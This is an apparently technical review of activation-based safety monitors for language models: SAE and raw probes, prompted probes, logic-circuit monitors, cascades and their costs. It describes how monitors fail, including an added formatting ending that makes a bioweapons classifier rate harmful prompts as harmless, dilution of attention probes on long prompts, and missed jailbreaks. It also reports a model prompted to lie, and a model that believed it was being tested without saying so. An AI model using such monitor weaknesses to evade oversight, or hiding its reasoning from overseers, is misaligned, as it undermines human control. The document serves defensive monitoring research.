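A good score is sometimes possible without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features. In 91.3% of the texts that activated a feature, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cut the text around that token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read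 the descriptions.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. When he instead assumed random positions for the marks in texts that did not activate the feature, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880. A rule based only on the number of marks, not their positions, reached 0.969.

The language models don't seem to have used the pattern. In the few tests where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also ran simulation tests on texts cut at random positions, which removed the pattern. One scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true values when it used the correct descriptions, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. The descriptions therefore contained real information about the features, but not nearly enough to predict their values accurately.

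### When the description is wrong

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single feature for each of their datasets and had GPT-4o describe it. The table shows how well some of these features separated the two classes on their own.

| Task | AUROC | Description of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | References to female individuals |
| News article is fake or real | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organizations |
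| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Place is in the United Kingdom | 0.978 | Professional roles, locations and organizations |
| Headline is from the Obama administration | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation |

The first two descriptions make sense, since a feature for women can identify men by being inactive. The Italian case clearly fails. A feature that separates Italian places from others almost perfectly must respond to something connected with Italy, but someone reading its description would probably dismiss the feature as irrelevant. Perhaps the texts that activated it most strongly were author lists with Italian names.

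Another feature, described as mathematical or programming notation, had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on three news-topic tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was classifying texts by their length, which the description alone would not have revealed.

### Finding faults in the training data

The best-supported benefit of readable features is that they help people check training data, and three teams found problems this way. Bricken and colleagues looked at the texts that activated the most important features in their bioweapons classifier. One feature that strongly predicted "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as paper length or italics. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

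To test whether the classifiers depended on this pattern, they took 300 harmful prompts and added each of three endings that activated the feature, making 900 new prompts. One ending asked for a short abstract and keywords in italics. The classifiers had rated the original prompts as very likely to be harmful, but rated almost all the altered ones as harmless. The classifier on raw activations did this too, so it had learned the same flaw even though a person could not see it by reading the weights.

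For comparison, they looked for texts that activated the raw coordinates with the largest weights. These texts often contained phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", and the raw classifier still classified most of the harmful prompts correctly when such phrases were added. But a single coordinate has no fixed meaning, so this was a weak way to find out what the classifier had learned. It is better to look for texts that get an extreme score from the whole classifier.

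Smith and colleagues found a simpler fault when they combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless requests were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. The datasets also differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets. The researchers standardized the formatting before training their final probes.

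Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar clue in a dataset of texts written by people or by ChatGPT. A feature that mainly fired on periods and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI-written texts more often ended with a period and the human ones with a space. The feature's description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", didn't mention punctuation, so the researchers found this flaw in the dataset by looking at where the feature fired.

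They also found errors in the labels of CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including sentences labelled as grammatical, such as "He will can go". Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. The true error rate is probably lower, because the supposed errors include "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which has an unusual word order but is grammatical.

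This single feature was about as accurate as both an SAE probe with 128 features and a raw probe on the full set of relabelled test sentences. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single feature agreed with the vote most often and the raw probe least often. A classifier based on one feature may be less able to learn the errors in the labels.

### Could a raw probe have found the same faults?

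Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a person could interpret the raw probe in both of their cases. They ran the raw probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the tokens with the highest average scores were mostly punctuation. For CoLA, they looked at sentences labeled grammatical that the raw probe classified as ungrammatical, and many of the labels were wrong.

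Smith and colleagues accept that simpler methods might have worked as well. But they say it isn't clear they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. Having features ready to inspect made the problem easy to notice.

Sparse autoencoders still have two practical advantages. Websites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and example texts for many features. An autoencoder can also separate several patterns that a raw probe combines into one direction. If a probe relies on question marks, brackets and violent words, its highest-scoring texts may mix all three. With a separate feature for each pattern, a person can examine them one at a time.

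The autoencoder doesn't need to come from the monitored model, because the faults are in the data. An operator could check a dataset with a small public model that already has autoencoders, then use the cleaned data to train a raw probe on a larger model. This would provide much of the benefit without using SAE features in the final monitor.

### Removing features that look irrelevant

If feature descriptions were reliable, an operator could improve a monitor by removing features that seem unrelated to the task. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on changed data, it recovered only a little of the performance that two of their probes had lost.

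Pruning features seems to have made the probe worse on a third task, recognizing politicians. According to the paper's main text, AUROC increased by 0.077, but according to the appendix, pruning failed on this task, so AUROC must have decreased.

Feature descriptions can be misleading about which feature will work best on new data. In the "living room" task, the feature that OpenAI's o1 model ranked as least relevant, described as scientific equipment and materials, had an AUROC of 0.65 on the French texts, slightly above the 0.64 of the top-ranked feature. The researchers suggest that its description may be inaccurate or that the translated test set may contain a spurious pattern.

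### Rules short enough to read

A list of 1,000 weights is hard to follow even if every feature has a perfect description. Bricken and colleagues therefore also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a sequence of yes-or-no checks. Their simplified example has two levels and three features, which respond to dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. The thresholds are close to zero, so each check effectively tests whether a feature fired.

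Bricken and colleagues evaluated decision trees with up to five levels, a depth chosen on validation data. A person can follow every path through such a tree, but the trees had a lower AUROC than logistic regression. The researchers suggest using trees when ease of understanding matters more than performance.

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, take the idea further with a monitor that is a small logical circuit. GateWatch first converts each feature into three yes-or-no values, for whether it fires at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. It then ranks these values by how much their frequency differs between the two classes:

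r = | P(value is yes, given a positive text) − P(value is yes, given a negative text) |

GateWatch builds circuits from the highest-ranked values using AND, OR, NOT and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). One method searches directly for short logical expressions. Another trains a logistic regression, rounds its weights, converts the rounded model into an equivalent circuit and removes the gates that matter least. A third uses gradient descent to select the gates. GateWatch can then use the circuit that is most accurate on validation data.

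The table shows average accuracy on 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks with Gemma-2-9B. The GateWatch results come from direct search with a limit of five gates.

| Monitor | Activations used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best raw probe | Last token, layer 20 | 83.84% |
| SAE probe | Last token, layer 20 | 81.66% |
| GateWatch | All tokens, all 42 layers | 80.49% |
| GateWatch | Last token, layer 20 | 74.02% |

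GateWatch's circuits used 3.8 features on average. With the same access to activations as the SAE probe, they were 7.64 percentage points less accurate, which is the better measure of how much accuracy the short rules lose. They came within 1.17 points of the probe when they had access to many more activations than it did.

Once the features are fixed, the logical form lowers performance very little. When Spanioli and David gave the same few features to logistic regression, a neural network and other classifiers, they scored between 80.39% and 80.61%. Most of the performance loss must therefore come from using so few features or from reducing each feature to yes or no.

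The second step can lose information about how strongly each feature fires. In the worked example, the passage "Bob punches Joe" had a pooled value of 4.0 for the assault feature and 1.5 for the sport feature, and logistic regression gave a 0.88 probability of violence. A rule such as "assault AND NOT sport" would classify the passage as harmless because both features fire.

With its wider access, GateWatch beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points on 13 tasks that depend mainly on which concepts appear in a text, such as detecting spam. It did worse than the probe by 5.58 points on 11 tasks about relations between sentences or ideas. Short rules therefore seem better suited to finding particular topics than to judging whether a request is harmful in context.

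A person can also follow a rule's exact logic without learning why it works. GateWatch classified CoLA sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical with 80.0% accuracy, slightly better than the best raw probe. But the descriptions of two of the rule's three features concern financial or scientific results and legal terms. Another rule classifies whether a sentence answers a question, using features described as intellectual property, social activism and crisis terminology.

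Spanioli and David acknowledge that descriptions can be vague or wrong, and they haven't tested whether the circuits are easier for people to understand than a linear probe's largest weights.

### Do the features a probe uses drive the model's behavior?

A probe can detect information that the model barely uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", and examined a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones.

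The probe works on raw activations, but an autoencoder can divide its score approximately among features. If w is the probe's direction, fᵢ is the value of feature i and dᵢ is that feature's direction in the decoder, then:

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

One ranking of the features used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. Another used how sensitive the difference between the model's True and False logits was to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

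They then subtracted selected features from the activation and let the model continue. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer and how much it changed the probe's score, relative to the original score. Each group contains 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
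| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction influences the model. But the features most aligned with it were a poor guide to the source of that influence. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a value of 8 adds 2.4. Anyone explaining a monitor's decision should therefore rank features by their contribution to the score as well as by their alignment.

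Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed some of the model's answers but did not make it honest. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from True to False and only 4 changed the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features influence which answer the model gives, but these results don't show that they are a mechanism for deception.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that the features a probe relies on can depend on an arbitrary setting. They trained logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights, and training accuracy was always at least 98%. A mild penalty kept about 23 of the unpenalized probe's 30 most important features, while the strongest kept only about four. A person can therefore get very different explanations from probes with nearly the same accuracy.

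These experiments cover one model and mainly one task, and they are less relevant to some monitors than to others. A monitor that looks for violence in users' messages can work well with features that have no effect on the model's reply. But an operator who wants to know why a model lied, or to stop it from lying by changing its features, needs evidence about which features cause the lying.

### What is readable in a prompted probe

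A person can read the question in a prompted probe, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and see what the operator wants to detect. The direction that the probe learns is not easy to read. Its weights come from labelled examples, so the probe could rely on question marks or formatting if these predict the labels.

A person also can't tell from the prompt's wording alone what the probe has learned to detect, because the unexplained labels "A" and "B" worked about as well on average as named classes for two of the models in *Prompted to Discriminate*.

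The model's own Yes or No answer is simpler to interpret because it involves no fitted weights. A person can read the full task in the question, but can't see from it how the model reaches its answer.

An operator could examine a prompted probe the same way as a raw one, by running it on many texts and reading the highest-scoring ones, but each text would need the monitoring question attached. Training an SAE probe on the prompted activations would instead give the operator a list of features.

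Tillman and Mossing trained such probes but measured only their classification performance. They did not describe the features or test whether people could understand them, and they left open whether probes with and without a question rely on shared representations.

Features at the end of a prompt may be harder to interpret usefully. The model is about to answer there, so an important feature might just represent an upcoming "Yes". An operator who read an accurate description of that feature would learn that the model judged the passage violent, but not what in the passage led to that judgment. Existing feature descriptions could also be misleading, because they are usually based on ordinary text and a feature may respond to different things inside a monitoring template.

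## What does each monitor cost, and which should be used when?

A raw probe takes the least compute to run. An operator with some labels will usually do best starting with a raw probe that pools over all tokens and sending its doubtful cases to a prompted model. The compute needed for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is harder to justify unless a suitable one already exists or people need to read the features.

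### What an operator pays for

| Monitor | Labels | One-off training | Extra work per message | When the monitored model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted answer | None | None | A pass over passage and question | Recheck wording and threshold |
| Raw probe | Many | Logistic regression | A weighted sum | Refit the probe |
| SAE probe | Many | Autoencoder, then logistic regression | Selected features at every token | Adapt the autoencoder, reselect features, refit |
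| Prompted probe | Fewer | Logistic regression | A pass over passage and question | Refit the probe |
| Prompted SAE probe | Unclear | Autoencoder, then logistic regression | Both of the above | Same as for an SAE probe |

The autoencoder is by far the largest one-off cost. If activations have 4,096 numbers, an autoencoder with 512,000 features has 2.1 billion weights in its encoder and as many in its decoder, which makes it about half the size of an 8-billion-parameter language model. The monitored model also has to process all the training text. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes a first analysis of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, that needed one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens. These take up about 33 terabytes after compression, and collecting them at 100 tokens per second would take almost a year. Tillman and Mossing trained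 on nearly 50 times as many tokens. One autoencoder supplies features for every category, so an operator can spread this cost over many monitors.

Running the full encoder also takes a lot of computation. In the example above, it uses 2.1 billion multiplications per token, about a quarter of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses for its own processing. Computing only 1,000 selected features reduces that to about 4 million, or 0.05% of the model's own multiplications. An encoder on the same GPU also leaves less memory for the stored attention results of users' conversations, and each monitored layer needs its own encoder. Spanioli and David avoided most of this overhead by loading only the features their circuits use, and a model running 1,000 GateWatch monitors kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput.

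When a developer updates the monitored model, its activations change. The operator can refit a raw probe by running the labelled passages through the new model and repeating the regression. An SAE probe may need a new or adapted autoencoder first. Tillman and Mossing adapted their autoencoder from the base model to the chat model with 7.7 billion tokens, about 6% of the original training text, so adapting one probably takes much less compute than training a new one. The operator can avoid the problem by probing a separate small model, called a sidecar, that stays the same when the main model changes, but must then run the sidecar on every message.

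### Tillman and Mossing's recommendations

Tillman and Mossing base their advice on which resources are scarce, and assume that the operator won't fine-tune a model for the task:

- If compute at monitoring time is plentiful, asking the model directly is often a strong baseline.
- If labels are plentiful too, a prompted probe should do better.
- If labels and training compute are plentiful but monitoring has to be cheap, an SAE probe may be the best choice.
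- If compute is limited in both training and monitoring, a raw probe is reasonable, and more labels will improve it considerably.

Later evidence supports the advice on prompted probes, though it comes from research datasets, such as those in *Prompted to Discriminate*, rather than deployed systems. The case for SAE probes is weaker. Tillman and Mossing compared them with a probe on the last token's raw activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that an attention probe on raw activations removed most of the advantage of max-pooled SAE probes in their tests. An operator who can't run a second pass should therefore try an attention probe before training an autoencoder.

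### Rakuten's monitor for personal data

Direct questions work better on some models than on others. When Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to find personal data in text, the model's answers had an F1 of 51%, while an SAE probe on the same model reached 96%. Only the probe was trained on labelled examples, so the gap reflects training as well as access to activations. Goodfire notes that fine-tuning can also work for this task.

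Much larger models had accuracy comparable to the probe's when asked directly, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much as the probe and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. These models are from 2025, so the ratios may have changed.

The saving comes from using a small model and would be nearly the same with a probe on raw activations. Rakuten's autoencoder has 32,768 features on activations of 4,096 numbers, so its encoder has 134 million weights, less than 2% as many as the sidecar has. Goodfire chose the SAE probe because it had higher recall on real messages.

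The fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier matched or exceeded the SAE probe's recall and is considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, so it may be the better choice for a single fixed task. Goodfire argues that an operator who already runs a sidecar can add many more probes with negligible extra compute and without affecting the existing ones. To teach a fine-tuned classifier a new category, a developer has to retrain it and check that it hasn't become worse at the old ones, or run a second classifier beside it.

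### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can be about a million tokens long. When they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, an attention probe missed 88% of these requests placed inside or beside large amounts of code, and a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99%.

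The attention probe fails because its weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt. Suppose q · h is 8 at one harmful token and 0 at every other token. The harmful token then gets e⁸ (about 2,981) times the weight of each other token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it gets 75% of the total weight, but in one of 900,000 tokens it gets only 0.3%, so the score is almost entirely an average of harmless code.

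Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a prompt with a million tokens has many chances to score high by accident. One version of the MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and another version flagged 82% of them.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two methods. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then keeps the highest average:

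score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. In the example above, the harmful token gets 99.7% of the weight in its window, regardless of the prompt's length. If a single misleading token's neighbors also receive weight, that token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum. The probe has ten sets of these weights, called heads.

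The table shows error rates in per cent. The last column is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | New jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
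| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe performed nearly as well without any long training examples.

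The probe built by Kramár and colleagues costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a stronger argument for using it than its accuracy. They write that one variant outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their own results its weighted error is 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%. Both kinds of monitor missed many of the jailbreaks that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the test, so neither reliably defends against a determined attacker.

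The probe's design affected its error much more than the random starting point for training did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Picking the best of these on validation data lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5% for a typical starting point. They also used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. It found designs similar to MultiMax on its own, and its final probe did about as well as the probe selected on validation data.

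This comparison shows that an operator can greatly improve a raw probe by changing how it pools tokens, which takes much less compute than training an autoencoder. The comparison did not include SAE probes or prompted probes.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Tillman and Mossing's recommendations treat asking the model and probing it as alternatives, but an operator can use both. In two-stage monitoring, also called a cascade, a probe scores every message and a prompted model examines only the doubtful ones. With two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the rule for a probe score s is:

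- s ≤ τ₁: treat the message as harmless
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: ask the larger model
- s ≥ τ₂: flag the message

If the rule sends a fraction d of messages to the larger model, the average cost per message is the probe's cost plus d times the larger model's cost. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error by sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide, though, and overlap for most of the settings they compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash despite costing more.

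In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested a similar system for "high-stakes" conversations, where a wrong answer could cause real harm. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples and removed those that a word-counting classifier labeled most confidently, so that probes could not rely on words such as "emergency". They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcripts and mental health discussions.

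The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as prompted models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the computation, assuming the monitored model had already produced the activations. But at a 1% false-positive rate, a probe detected only about 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with about 55% for a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

McKenzie and colleagues also improved the probe by adding a small number of labelled examples from the target data. Its average AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 examples and above 0.97 with 256, higher than that of the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. For an operator with a probe trained on synthetic data, labelling a few hundred real messages may therefore be a better use of effort than an autoencoder. This option isn't available where privacy rules out training on real messages, as at Rakuten.

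The second stage took the messages whose probe scores were closest to the median and averaged the two monitors' predictions for them. This combination outperformed either monitor alone at various budgets. Adding a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters improved the results even though that model alone was worse than the probe, so the two monitors probably make different mistakes. For example, the probe labelled "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, an error that a model reading the whole sentence could plausibly correct.

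The best pooling method depends on the concept. McKenzie and colleagues found that taking the maximum over short windows did worse than averaging or attention, the opposite of the result for Gemini. A cyberattack request can be one sentence in a million tokens, while the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context.

### One million messages

Suppose a service receives one million messages, 100 of which are harmful. A probe with 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 43 harmful messages and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only one alarm in 234 is real. The prompted 70-billion-parameter model, with 55% recall at the same false-positive rate, catches 12 more harmful messages, and one alarm in 183 is real. For half of the probe's alarms to be real, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.004%. A test set with 1,000 harmless messages is far too small to measure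 such a rate.

A second stage can reduce the number of alarms people must review. Suppose the operator sends all 10,042 flagged messages to a larger model that confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones (both rates are invented). People then review about 239 messages, of which 39 are harmful, and the larger model processes only 1% of the traffic.

The 57 harmful messages that the probe missed never reach the second stage. The operator can catch more of them by lowering the probe's threshold, but this requires more second-stage checks. When harmful messages are this rare, most messages that score above the upper threshold τ₂ may still be harmless, so the operator may want the larger model to check those too.

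A prompted probe could serve as the second stage, since its extra pass adds little total compute when only 1% of messages need it. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor McKenzie and colleagues tested this. This setup would suit an operator who has labels but finds the model's own Yes or No answers unreliable.

### Choosing by situation

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| No labels, light traffic | A capable model, asked directly |
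| Few labels, light traffic | Prompted probe |
| Some labels, heavy traffic | Pooled raw probe, with a prompted model for doubtful cases |
| Many labels, one fixed category | Small fine-tuned classifier |
| Suitable autoencoder available, training data differ from real traffic | SAE probe, tested against a pooled raw probe |

Choosing a monitor is hardest when traffic is heavy and there are no labels. An operator can generate synthetic examples, as McKenzie and colleagues did, or look for single neurons that already respond to the target content. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labels or an autoencoder, using the passages that activate them and their contribution to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than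 classifiers trained on labels.

### SAE monitors and current practice

Demand for activation monitors is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, rather than on a complete account of how models work. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

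Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. These include both raw probes and sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, so the shift doesn't clearly favor SAEs.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another approach from Anthropic, which translates activations into text. It has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the list of features. One copy of the language model turns an activation into text, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention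 this.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so an auditor has to check important findings by other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. The descriptions also take a lot of compute, because a model as large as the monitored one has to write each one. An SAE probe needs only a weighted sum per selected feature and token. Text descriptions therefore seem better suited to audits and to messages that a less compute-intensive monitor has already flagged, while any monitor that runs on every message has to compete with the raw probe on compute.
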